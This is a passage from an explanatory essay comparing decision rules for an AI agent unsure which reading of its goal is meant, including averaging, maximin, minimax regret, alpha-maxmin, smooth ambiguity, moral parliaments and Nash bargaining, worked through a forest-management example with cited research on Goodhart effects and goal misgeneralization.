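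The second premise is that the rule makes an agent defensive even when nothing is working against it. Suppose a tennis match is over and the agent doesn't know who won. If its set of credences for one player's victory includes both 0 and 1, it will refuse a bet at a billion to one on the player of its choice. An expected-value agent becomes just as defensive when it has evidence of an opponent, but stops being defensive when the evidence suggests there is none. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian agents avoid part of this problem because they can learn which hypotheses hold.

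Soares's third premise is that an expected-value agent can express caution through its utilities. He would take a certain $100 over a bet on a thousand-sided die that loses $898 on one face and pays $101 on the others. The bet averages a tenth of a cent more, but he would decline it because losing $898 hurts more than the extra dollars help. If the same numbers were utilities, he would take the bet, because they would already account for how much the loss hurts. He concludes that the special rule adds no useful caution beyond what an expected-value agent can already have.

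This conclusion is weaker when the utilities are in doubt. Soares concedes that worst-case thinking may suit people, who are overconfident and seldom know their own utilities. A designer who scores three readings of "forest health" is in that position. Soares's complaint that the worst-case rule divides uncertainty arbitrarily is also weaker here, because there is a real difference between facts the agent can observe and an intention that no observation of the forest will reveal.

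### When averaging is cautious

Averaging can produce caution if the scores reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose planting would ruin the soil permanently and scored −1,000 under R3. With a credence of 0.02 in R3, planting's average would fall to 5.39 − 20, or about −14.6. The agent would then thin, because Thin still averages 3.90. If thinning also scored −1,000 under R3, its average would be about −16.1 and the agent would do nothing. Unlike a maximin agent, it stops planting only when the possible loss is large enough. Planting has a higher average than doing nothing until the loss under R3 exceeds about 270 points.

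Stuart Armstrong has examined when an agent can safely maximise a mixture of possible goals. He is concerned with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises it. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), an agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables, with diminishing returns on each. It knows five variables that people care about, and it knows that they also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. Some of the variables it is unsure about take 40 times as much of the budget to raise.

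If the agent's goal includes only the five known variables, it spends 200 on each and nothing on the unknown ones. If it maximises the expected mean of all 105 variables that matter, it spends something on the cheap unknown variables but almost nothing on the expensive ones. Armstrong then makes the goal fragile by setting its value to the lowest of the 105. With 40 expensive variables, there is about a 99% chance that people care about at least one of them, so the agent raises all 1,005 variables, known and unknown.

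The minimum in this last version is part of the goal, because people need all 105 things together. The agent still averages over its uncertainty about which things those are. Similarly, an owner might want biomass, diversity and healthy soil all at once. That is a fourth reading of "forest health", and the agent can assign it a probability.

In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Armstrong explains why diminishing returns matter. A robot is unsure whether its reward lies at the left or right end of a corridor, and thinks left slightly more likely. With linear rewards, it should go left and stay there forever. Armstrong suggests that people find this alarming because their own values aren't linear, so twice as much friendship doesn't make up for having no fun. With even mildly diminishing returns, the robot keeps visiting both ends. Similarly, suppose an agent is dividing 100 hectares between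 biomass and diversity, with credences of 0.51 and 0.49. If benefits rise in proportion to area, biomass gets all 100 hectares. If they rise with the square root of area, biomass gets 52 and diversity gets 48.

Armstrong concludes that people needn't unduly fear Goodhart effects if four conditions hold:

- The agent averages over the readings and doesn't simply act on the most probable one.
- The intended reading is on the list, and its credence isn't reduced merely because it is complicated.
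- The readings' scores are on comparable scales.
- The readings include any diminishing returns in what people want.

MacAskill and colleagues give a further reason for the first condition. Suppose one theory has a credence of 40% and another has 60%. If a person notices that the second theory comes in two slightly different versions, with 30% each, the first becomes the most probable, although nothing relevant has changed. An average weighted by credence isn't affected by this split.

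An agent that is uncertain about its goal will not necessarily act cautiously. Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) describes an agent that counts pieces of metal as a proxy for nails. Suppose the true goal is equally likely to be the number of nails or twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails. The average of the two is the number of pieces, so the agent behaves as if it had no doubts about the proxy. It becomes more careful only if it knows that errors tend to go in a particular direction.

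### Invented credences, missing readings and strong search

Gilboa and Marinacci's complaint about arbitrary credences matters most when small changes in those credences would alter the decision. Small changes don't alter the choice of Plant. With the soil reading at a probability of 0.02, Plant remains the best action unless the biomass reading is more than 1.75 times as likely as the diversity reading. Plantation, the single-species scheme, is more sensitive, since a shift of three percentage points was enough to make its average negative.

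Defenders of averaging reply that an agent can correct its credences from experience. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, imagines people who estimate that they care about one in twelve of the objects a robot might crush. After several accidents, they raise their estimate to one in nine and then one in six, but the true figure is one in three. The robot notices that they always guess too low and goes straight to one in three. But such corrections need a record of past mistakes, which an agent facing a new kind of decision won't have. Maximin largely escapes this objection because it doesn't weigh readings by probability, although someone must still judge which readings are plausible enough to list.

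If the true reading isn't on the list, both rules can fail. Armstrong concedes in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) that an AI whose goal mentions only world GDP and human survival will give no weight to happiness, however it combines the two. Averagers can partly address this by assigning some probability to unlisted things being valuable. In Armstrong's example, the robot assumes every unfamiliar object has a one-in-six chance of being valuable and plans its route accordingly. This protects objects the robot can recognise, but not kinds of value its model leaves out.

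In a comment on Armstrong's post, Wei Dai objected that an agent which never resolves its uncertainty could waste enormous resources on things people might value but don't. Armstrong accepted this loss as better than the likely failure of maximising a wrong goal.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that some researchers recommend sets of probabilities because an agent's hypotheses may not include the truth. But a set of readings protects only what those readings mention. A maximin agent's one accidental advantage is that it leaves things alone more often, which helps if leaving them alone is harmless.

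Strong search is a more serious problem for averaging. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski argues that an average of slightly wrong goals is just another slightly wrong goal, and that it may fail just as badly under enough optimisation. Even if the true reading is on the list, averaging can choose an action that scores 0 under it when its credence is below one half. Suppose all readings are scored from 0 to 1 and the true reading has a credence of 0.4. An action that scores 0 under the true reading and 1 under all the others averages 0.6, so it beats an action that scores 1 under the true reading and 0 under the others, which averages 0.4.

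Demski acknowledges that readings that fit the same evidence will usually overlap, which makes such extreme sacrifices less likely. Armstrong replies that they are also less likely if each reading includes steep losses when something essential disappears. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives a statistical reason for hope. If extreme errors are rare enough, the actions with the highest scores tend to combine some error with some real value. For example, if real value and error are independent and follow the same normal distribution around zero, an action with a score of 6 has an expected real value of 3.

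The minimum of several slightly wrong goals is also a slightly wrong goal, so Demski's first argument applies to maximin too. His second argument does not, because the minimum score that maximin guarantees doesn't depend on how probable the agent thinks the true reading is.

Armstrong answers that designers can use any good reason for taking the minimum to improve the average instead. If they fear a particular disaster, they can decide how much they would give up to avoid it and include that in the scores. The agent can then weigh the danger against other gains, which a maximin agent can't do. For example, if the soil score were the lowest at −5, a maximin agent would raise it to −4.99 even if that cut the biomass and diversity scores from 1,000 to 0.

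But designers can score only the dangers they can describe, and small errors in the scores can matter. Plantation averages 48 if its diversity score is −900, but −1 if the score is −1,000. Armstrong allows that a minimum might be safer in practice if people are bad at turning their preferences into an elaborate mixture, though he still expects the mixture to be safer.

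## The case for milder caution: minimax regret, alpha-maxmin and smooth ambiguity

Economists and statisticians have developed several rules for an agent with an ambiguous goal that fall between averaging over the readings and assuming the worst. Under minimax regret, the agent chooses the action with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available action. Under alpha-maxmin, it takes a weighted average of each action's best and worst scores. Under smooth ambiguity, it averages over all the readings but gives extra weight to low scores. Each rule can lead the forest agent to plant, and each has its own weakness.

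### Minimax regret

Maximin ignores what the agent misses by doing nothing. Minimax regret counts a missed benefit as a loss. The agent chooses the action a that minimises

max over i of (uᵢ* − uᵢ(a)),

where uᵢ* is the highest score that any available action achieves under reading i. In the forest, the highest scores are 10 for biomass, 5 for diversity and 0 for soil, which gives these regrets:

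| Action | R1 biomass | R2 diversity | R3 soil | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Thin | 0 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Plant | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Under minimax regret, the agent plants because the one point of damage to the soil is smaller than the 10 points of biomass the agent might forgo by doing nothing. Under maximin, that one point was enough to rule out planting.

Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret to maximin for planning with an unknown reward function, partly because it comes with a guarantee. If the chosen policy has a greatest regret of δ (4 for planting), no other policy beats it by more than δ under any of the possible rewards.

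Minimax regret compares actions only within a reading, so the readings don't need a common zero point. Adding 20 to all three soil scores switched the maximin choice to Plant, but it leaves every regret unchanged. The readings do need a common unit, which Nash bargaining doesn't require. If all the biomass scores doubled, Plant's greatest regret would rise to 8, and the agent would switch to thinning, whose greatest regret would be 7. The expected-value rule would also switch to thinning.

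The agent can lower its greatest regret further by mixing actions. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (D'Adamo, 2023) cites the economist Charles Manski's finding that planners who don't know whether a treatment helps or harms can minimise their greatest regret by treating only part of the population, chosen at random. Similarly, if the forest agent can plant part of the forest and thin the rest, with scores in proportion to area, planting 64% and thinning 36% lowers its greatest regret to about 2.5.

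### How a rejected option can change the choice

The main defect of minimax regret is that an action's regret depends on which other actions are available, so adding an option that the agent rejects can change its choice among the rest. Suppose the forest agent discovers a fourth action, Fertilise, which scores 20 for biomass and −30 for both diversity and soil. Its greatest regret is 35, so the agent rejects it. But Fertilise raises the best biomass score from 10 to 20, which adds 10 to the biomass regret of every other action. The greatest regret is now 20 for Nothing, 14 for Plant and 10 for Thin, so the agent switches from planting to thinning.

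Minimax regret does more damage when a more extreme option is available. Plantation, the single-species scheme, scored 1,000 for biomass, −900 for diversity and −50 for soil. If the agent adds it to the original three actions, the greatest regret is 1,000 for Nothing, 994 for Plant, 990 for Thin and 905 for Plantation. Plantation has the lowest figure, so the agent replaces the whole forest with one species. Minimax regret gives a missed gain of 1,000 points the same weight as a loss of 1,000 points, so it offers little protection against the extreme schemes that a strong optimiser tends to find.

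Weighting regret by the credences doesn't solve this. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) describes a rule in which an agent considers several probability distributions and gives each a weight between 0 and 1, according to how likely it is to be right. The agent multiplies the expected regret under each distribution by its weight before taking the maximum. The forest agent could use one distribution per reading, with weights of 1 each for biomass and diversity and about 0.04 for soil, in proportion to their credences.

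The weights keep an unlikely reading from determining the choice. If planting scored −50 for soil, ordinary minimax regret would favour thinning, but the weighted soil regret would be only about 2, so the agent would still plant. Having fertilise on the menu would still change the choice, because it changes the regret under the biomass reading, which has full weight. Halpern and Leung also show that a regret minimiser can reverse its own plans as earlier choices remove options from the menu.

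Some economists defend this dependence on the menu. If an agent with a single set of credences minimised its average regret, the menu would make no difference, because a new option would add the same amount to the average regret of every existing action. The ranking would match the expected-value rule. The menu matters only when the agent takes a maximum over several possibilities. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) therefore counts a decision maker as perceiving ambiguity if irrelevant options affect their choices. *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring, 2009) argues that robust choice inherently depends on context and can legitimately break the usual consistency conditions.

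This defence is more convincing for a doctor choosing among a few established treatments than for an AI agent. The agent's menu of options depends on where and how long it has searched, which has nothing to do with what the owner meant.

### Tests of minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier compared minimax regret with maximin on a problem similar to the forest agent's. A planner knew how its actions affected the world, but had only an upper and lower bound for each reward. It could narrow the bounds by asking a simulated user yes-or-no questions. They used 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, so 50 unknown rewards.

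The researchers tried two ways of choosing questions. In the first, the planner asked about the reward with the widest bounds. In the second, it also considered how much each reward mattered to its current policy or to the policy that would cause it most regret. With minimax regret and the second method, the planner found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average, and could prove that its policy was optimal after fewer than 100. Its policies were much closer to the true optimum than the maximin policies were. Except in the early stages, they also had better worst-case values, even though maximin optimises those values directly.

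The planner did well because it asked about the right rewards. At the end, the total width of the bounds was still 68% of what it had been at the start, and the planner had not asked about most of the rewards. In a second test, it allocated computing resources between two servers, a problem with 90 states and 900 possible questions about rewards. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. Those questions covered about 12% of the state-action pairs, while the maximin planner's covered 68%.

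These results are good for an agent that can ask questions, but they are weaker evidence about one that must act immediately, since much of the advantage came from asking better questions. The true rewards were always within the planner's bounds, whereas a real agent's list of possible interpretations of the goal might omit the intended one. Minimax regret also takes more computation. Exact solutions were practical only for small problems, though a faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

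Regret can also guide training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied agents that learn a proxy instead of the intended goal. In one example, a simulated mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that learns to go to the corner does almost as well in training as one that learns to find cheese, but fails when the cheese is elsewhere.

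The researchers proved two theorems about this problem. They assumed that training is imperfect and stops within some small distance ε of the best possible result, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- If training maximises average reward, and the share of mazes that distinguish the goals is no more than ε, the agent may end up pursuing the proxy.
- If training minimises the greatest expected regret, the agent's expected reward under the true goal is within ε of the best possible, whatever mix of those mazes it later meets.

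The second theorem holds because a mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in the rare mazes. An adversary that picks mazes to maximise regret will keep picking those mazes until the mouse learns to find the cheese.

Regret here ranges over environments, not over rival readings of the goal. There is one true reward function, which the researchers assume gives a reliable signal even in the rare mazes. The forest agent's difficulty is that nobody has told it which reward function is true.

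The experiments used three grid worlds: the corner mazes, mazes with cheese and a dish, and mazes with keys and chests. The share of mazes that distinguished the goals ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines. Agents trained on randomly drawn mazes learned the true goal only when that share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and 1% in the third. In the corner mazes, every regret-based method succeeded at a share of 1%. The best method, which edited mazes and calculated exactly how much reward was available in each, succeeded at every share tested above zero.

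However, training didn't always find the policy with the lowest maximum regret. An adversary usually has to estimate how much reward is available, and when the best method relied on such estimates in the keys-and-chests world, it did worse than ordinary training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that training for the best worst-case reward can teach an agent the wrong goal if some mazes offer little reward to any agent. An adversary can lower the agent's reward by choosing one of these mazes, but the agent learns nothing useful there. Such a maze causes little regret, because no other policy would have done much better. For the forest agent, these results are a reason to train on cases where more biomass does not mean more diversity, provided the owner can score them.

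### Alpha-maxmin

Under alpha-maxmin, also known as the Hurwicz criterion, the agent gives each action the score

α · minᵢ uᵢ(a) + (1 − α) · maxᵢ uᵢ(a),

and chooses the action with the highest score. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how pessimistic the agent is. At 1 the rule is maximin, and at 0 the agent looks only at the best case.

*Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (Pittarelli, 1988) gives an example that shows the appeal of alpha-maxmin. One action is worth between 4.8 and 6, and another between 4.7 and 950. A maximin agent takes the first action, which is 0.1 better in the worst case but 944 worse in the best case. An alpha-maxmin agent takes the second unless α is above about 0.9999.

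Alpha-maxmin also allows for people who sometimes prefer the unknown. Hill (2018) notes in *Decision under Uncertainty* that people tend to bet on the urn with the known mix when there are two colours, but on the urn with the unknown mix when there are ten. Maximin over a set of probabilities rules out this second preference.

In the forest, Thin scores 10 − 12α, Plant scores 6 − 7α and Nothing scores 0. The agent thins if α is below 0.8, plants if α is between 0.8 and 6/7 (about 0.86), and does nothing if α is above that. If Plantation is also an option, the agent would choose it for any α below about 0.52.

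Like maximin, alpha-maxmin leaves out the credences and every score between an option's best and worst. If Plant's diversity score fell from 5 to 0, its credence-weighted average would drop from 5.37 to 2.92, below Thin's 3.90, but the alpha-maxmin choice would stay the same at every α.

The agent can reintroduce credences by using a set of credence assignments and mixing an action's lowest and highest averages across the set, as Hill describes. If the forest agent caps its credence in soil at 0.1 and allows any split of the rest, it plants whenever α is above about 0.38. But the designer now has to choose both a set and an α. Hill notes that the two interact, which makes it hard to separate such an agent's beliefs from its caution.

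Saghafian (2021), in *Ambiguous Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, tested different values of α using records of 407 kidney-transplant patients. These patients take high doses of a drug that prevents rejection but can cause diabetes. At each visit, doctors choose the dose and decide whether to prescribe insulin. Saghafian built four models of how the patients' underlying health changed and used two learning methods to find treatment rules for different levels of pessimism.

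With one method, the estimated gain in quality of life was 42% higher than under the doctors' actual decisions at α = 0, and about 11% higher at α = 1. The difference doesn't show that optimism is better for patients, because Saghafian used the same α to calculate the gain. At α = 0, every treatment rule is evaluated under its most favourable model.

A simulation is a fairer comparison because the true model is known. Saghafian simulated 100 patients with 10 follow-up visits each, and gave the learning methods 10 models that were all wrong. The loss relative to an oracle that knew the true model and the best treatment rule was smallest when α was about 0.25. But the loss was under 0.6% at every α, so the choice of α hardly mattered, and Saghafian declines to generalise from the result.

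The study also kept the goal fixed, as a set of quality-of-life scores, and varied only the models of patients' health, so it gives little reason for setting α to 0.25 when the goal is ambiguous. With that α, the forest agent would choose thinning, the worst of the original three actions if the owner meant diversity.

### Smooth ambiguity

Under smooth ambiguity, the agent uses every score and every credence. It chooses the action that maximises

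Σᵢ pᵢ φ(uᵢ(a)),

where φ is an increasing function that flattens out as scores rise. Losing a point therefore matters more when the score is already low. A common choice is φ(x) = −exp(−θx), where a higher θ makes the agent more cautious. To compare actions in ordinary points, the agent can convert the result into the certain score that it would consider equally good:

−(1/θ) ln Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−θuᵢ(a)).

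The table gives this value for the forest actions. Nothing is always worth 0.

| θ | Thin | Plant | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 3.90 | 5.37 | Plant |
| 0.1 | 2.22 | 5.31 | Plant |
| 1 | −1.30 | 2.83 | Plant |
| 4 | −1.82 | −0.02 | Nothing |
| Very large | −2 | −1 | Nothing |

The top row gives the credence-weighted averages, and the bottom row gives the lowest scores. Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity*, explain why the rule's values move from the averages to the lowest scores. When θ is small, an action's value is roughly its average score minus θ/2 times the variance of its scores across the readings. As θ grows, the lowest score dominates the sum, and in the limit the agent follows maximin.

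They also show that the rule is equivalent to a worst case with a penalty. An imagined adversary may replace the agent's credences with any others, but incurs a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of credences, divided by θ. When θ is small, the penalty is large and the adversary changes little. As θ grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero, until the adversary can put all the weight on the worst reading. At θ = 1, the adversary's best reply to planting is to raise the credence of soil from 0.02 to about 0.92.

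The agent stops planting when θ reaches about 3.9. By that point, the biomass and diversity terms in Plant's sum are almost zero, which leaves only the soil term, 0.02 · exp(θ). The sum for Nothing is exactly 1, so planting is better as long as 0.02 · exp(θ) is less than 1, or θ is below ln 50 (about 3.91). The threshold would rise to about 6.9 if the credence in soil were 0.001, and fall to about 1.6 if it were 0.2. The size of the possible loss affects the threshold more than the credence does. If planting scored −10 for soil instead of −1, the threshold would fall to about 0.38.

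Smooth ambiguity also works well when Plantation is available. An agent using the expected-value rule chooses that scheme, but with a θ as small as 0.0001 the agent rejects it and plants. Any θ between 0.0001 and 3.9 gives the same result, so the designer doesn't need to set θ precisely.

Even a very cautious agent may still act if it can do so on a small scale. Suppose it can plant any share of the forest, with scores in proportion to area. At θ = 4, where planting the whole forest is slightly worse than doing nothing, it would plant about 22%. Because the average score from planting is positive, planting a small enough share is worthwhile at any finite θ. A maximin agent would still plant nothing, since even one tree lowers the worst possible score below zero.

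According to Hill, the rule also has the advantage of separating beliefs from attitudes to uncertainty. The credences represent what the agent believes, and φ represents how cautious it is. With maximin over a set of credences, by contrast, a wide set could reflect either poor evidence or a strong dislike of uncertainty. The separation is useful when different people are responsible for each part, as when climate scientists supply the facts and the public supplies the values.

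Supporters of averaging could count smooth ambiguity as a form of averaging. When each action has a known result, it is the expected-value rule applied to transformed scores, much like the diminishing returns that Armstrong recommends. When results are uncertain, the two rules differ because a smooth-ambiguity agent averages over physical outcomes before applying φ. The agent can therefore make the mistake in Soares's Game of Drawers. With equal credences for the two boxes and θ above about 0.35 per dollar, it opens the drawer that has a 99% chance of losing $1,000.

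The main defect of smooth ambiguity is that it needs credences, which may have no good basis. An agent that had interviewed thousands of forest owners and an agent that had guessed might both give soil a credence of 0.02, and with the same θ they would make the same choice. A designer could give the second agent a higher θ, but Hill objects to using a measure of attitude to represent the quality of evidence.

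Hill favours a rule in which the agent ranks its probability judgements by its confidence in them, and relies only on the more secure ones when the stakes are high. The forest agent could then use its rough credences to decide where to plant a few trees, but consider a much wider set of probabilities before replacing the whole forest. The designer would still have to decide how much confidence each decision requires.

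## The case for bargaining and voting among readings

The expected-value rule and smooth ambiguity both need the readings' scores on a common scale, which the forest agent's goal doesn't provide. Some philosophers who study uncertainty about which moral theory is true avoid the need for a common scale by imagining a negotiation. Each rival theory gets a share of influence that matches its credence, and the decision maker does whatever the parties would agree to. A designer could use the same methods for readings of a single goal, but not all the reasons for them apply there.

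### The moral parliament

In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), Nick Bostrom imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote. In an ordinary parliament, a theory with 51% of the seats could ignore all the others. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will decide each vote, with every option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to make concessions. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know this.

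Bostrom imagines a person who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total happiness. The utilitarian delegates would give way on most issues in return for getting their way on the few they care about most. The person might donate some income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) calls the lottery system proportional chances voting. In its example, Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 count only human welfare and favour the pie, 30 also count vertebrates and favour the linguine, 10 count all animals and favour the curry, and 20 forbid pork but accept either of the other dishes. Kira would eat the pie if she followed her most probable theory, and the linguine if she chose the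 dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. This is their judgement about how the negotiation would go, since the example doesn't specify how strong each delegate's preferences are.

A forest parliament would have 49 delegates for biomass, 49 for diversity and 2 for soil. Without a deal, they expect a lottery with a 49% chance of thinning, a 49% chance of planting and a 2% chance of doing nothing. The lottery's average scores are 7.84 for biomass, 1.47 for diversity and −0.98 for soil. No other action or lottery would raise one of these scores without lowering another, so the delegates have no deal to make, and thinning and planting tie in the vote. If one delegate moved from diversity to biomass, the agent would thin, although planting would still have the higher credence-weighted average,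 at 5.38 compared with 4.02 for thinning.

The parliament works better when a good compromise is available. Suppose the agent could also underplant, thinning the old trees lightly and planting new species beneath them, and that this scored 9 for biomass, 4 for diversity and −1 for soil. A 98% chance of underplanting and a 2% chance of doing nothing would raise the average scores to 8.82 for biomass and 3.92 for diversity, and leave soil at −0.98. The biomass and diversity delegates would both vote for it.

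Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* implements a moral parliament for dividing charitable funds. Users set the credences and choose among several decision procedures. The choice of procedure matters because the idea of a parliament doesn't determine which rules it should follow.

### Nash bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imagined debate with a formula based on the work of the mathematician John Nash. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what each party receives if the talks fail. Among the actions and lotteries that leave no party worse off than this, the agent chooses the one that maximises

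Πᵢ (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ,

where dᵢ is reading i's score at the disagreement point. Each reading's gain is raised to the power of its credence, so a more probable reading has more bargaining power. Multiplying the gains favours compromise. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, two theories score three options at (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The formula selects the middle option whenever the credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

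The formula needs no common scale. Doubling every biomass score, including the one at the disagreement point, multiplies every action's result by the same amount, so the choice doesn't change. The same doubling made the expected-value rule and minimax regret switch from planting to thinning. Splitting a reading into two identical copies doesn't change the choice either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original credence.

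However, the disagreement point is hard to justify. When people negotiate, there is usually a fact about what will happen if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that no such fact exists for imaginary parties, and they consider several candidates. In the forest, three of them give three different results:

| Disagreement point | Scores there (biomass, diversity, soil) | Result |
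|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0, 0, 0 | Always does nothing |
| Random dictator: a lottery over the readings' favourite actions, weighted by credence | 7.84, 1.47, −0.98 | Thins 49% of the time, plants 49%, does nothing 2% |
| Anti-utopia: each reading's lowest score among the available actions | 0, −2, −1 | Plants 98% of the time, does nothing 2% |

If the disagreement point is doing nothing, any chance of thinning or planting lowers the soil reading's score, so the only possible agreement is to do nothing. Bargaining then gives the same result as the veto rule, however small soil's credence is. With the random-dictator point, the lottery is already Pareto optimal: no reading's score can rise unless another's falls. The agent therefore keeps the lottery and acts 98% of the time, for a credence-weighted average of 4.54. With the anti-utopia point, the soil reading starts from its worst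 score, so it has little influence on the agreement. The agent nearly always plants, and the average rises to about 5.2.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose choosing whichever disagreement point makes the theory work best. But judging which one works best requires some prior view of what the agent ought to do, and the designer wanted a bargaining rule because that was unclear.

### Giving each view a share of the resources

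Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, offer a principled disagreement point. They treat each moral theory as a trader who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. The traders can make contracts with one another, but if no contract benefits them, each spends its own share as it likes. A donor torn between two charities therefore splits the money. Kaczmarek and colleagues find this intuitively right, and some large philanthropists already do it.

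Contracts matter when the theories would otherwise work against each other. Suppose a donor is evenly divided between a theory that favours creating happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. On each theory, full funding of its preferred charity is worth 10, full funding of the rival charity is worth −10, and full funding of malaria nets is worth 3. If each trader funds its own charity, the effects cancel out and the result is worth 0 on both theories. If the traders instead agree to spend everything on nets, the result is worth 3 on both.

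For choices that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket, which is a chance to decide the choice. In their example, a flood threatens giraffes in one mineshaft and canaries in another, and a rescuer can block either shaft or neither. One theory counts all the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. A coin toss between the rescues the two theories rank highest has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft saves some animals of each kind and is worth 16 on the first theory and 8 on the second, so the traders representing the theories agree to it before the toss.

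If the forest covered 100 hectares and scores were proportional to area, the market approach would thin 49 hectares, plant 49 and leave 2 alone. These scores equal those of the random-dictator lottery, so no contract can improve on them. This agent isn't paralysed, but it scores 0.83 points less on average than it would by planting everything.

The argument for proportional shares is weaker for readings than for moral theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues think moral uncertainty calls for a good compromise more than a good gamble. But there is no reason to give 49 hectares to a reading the owner never meant. Owners can also say which reading they meant, while nobody can settle a moral question that way.

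The argument from missing scales carries over from moral theories to readings, and one technical problem disappears. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have to assume that every moral theory ranks gambles by expected utility, though some don't. Readings meet this assumption because they are defined here as utility functions.

Supporters also say that bargaining prevents fanaticism, in which an improbable theory determines the decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, gives the example of a donor who has almost no faith in a religion but is told that a charity saves souls from eternal damnation. Under averaging, all the money may go to that charity, whereas under bargaining only a tiny share is spent according to the religion. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt agree that the Nash formula resists fanaticism better than averaging does, but they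 show that an improbable theory can still win if the disagreement point is bad enough for its rivals.

This resistance is a drawback when a serious warning is improbable. In the earlier case where planting scored −1,000 for soil, the expected-value agent stopped planting. A bargaining agent using the random-dictator point would still plant 49% of the time, because soil's 2% share is too small to win a concession from diversity.

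### Votes in trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents in small grid worlds to act on a vote among moral theories. A runaway trolley is heading for X people, with X from 1 to 10. In the simplest version, the agent can flip a switch so that the trolley hits one bystander instead. Under utilitarianism, which counts everyone harmed, doing nothing scores −X and switching scores −1. Under deontology, which here counts only harm the agent causes, doing nothing scores 0 and switching scores −1.

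In Nash voting, a separate neural network represents each theory and receives the same voting budget for each episode. At every step, the networks use votes from their budgets for or against the available actions. The program multiplies each network's votes by the credence in its theory, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The method is named after Nash equilibrium, in which each player responds as well as possible to the others. It doesn't use Nash's bargaining solution, and the networks can't make agreements.

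In the simplest version, the theory with the higher credence won no matter how many people were on the track, because both networks spent their whole budget on their preferred action. Ecoffet and Lehman made the vote more sensitive to the stakes by putting two trolley problems in each episode, with one budget for both. The networks didn't know how many lives the second problem would involve, so they saved votes when the first involved few.

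A second version offers a compromise:

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push a man onto the track to stop the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Switch the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting always led the agent to push the man or do nothing, even when the credences were almost equal. Ecoffet and Lehman then changed the training by randomly assigning each network utilitarianism, deontology or an artificial third theory, without revealing the other network's theory. This made it harder to tailor votes to a known opponent, and the agent sometimes chose to switch.

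These failures count against competitive voting more than against bargaining. With ten people on the track and equal credences, a coin toss between pushing and doing nothing averages −5.5 for utilitarianism and −2 for deontology. Switching is better for both, at −2 for utilitarianism and −1 for deontology, so two parties who could make a binding agreement would both accept switching.

Ecoffet and Lehman also tested variance voting, which rescales each theory's scores to the same spread and uses them directly as votes. It responded to stakes and found the compromise without any special training. But when they added a "doomsday" action that neither theory would choose, the agent often did nothing where it had previously switched. The new action greatly increased the spread of the utilitarian scores, which weakened the utilitarian vote on everything else. Minimax regret has a similar weakness,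 but adding the action did not affect Nash voting.

The experiments are better as illustrations than as measurements. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once, and where the results were unstable, they showed the plot they judged most representative. When they combined repeated problems with the compromise version, Nash voting never stabilized.

### Lotteries over serious outcomes

A random choice may be acceptable between two restaurants, but it is harder to accept when one outcome is a disaster. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider someone with 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley. Their lottery would give this person a 10% chance of having to push him. One of the three finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

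Repeating the lottery makes the problem worse. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine a theory with a credence of 0.1% that favours an action almost every other theory considers terrible, such as permanently shutting down the internet. If the agent holds a lottery for each decision, the chance that it takes the action at least once reaches 63% after 1,000 decisions. The agent could instead hold one lottery to choose a plan for its whole deployment. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would work in practice, because different teams would deploy many agents, each with its own lottery, and every change to the credences might require a new one.

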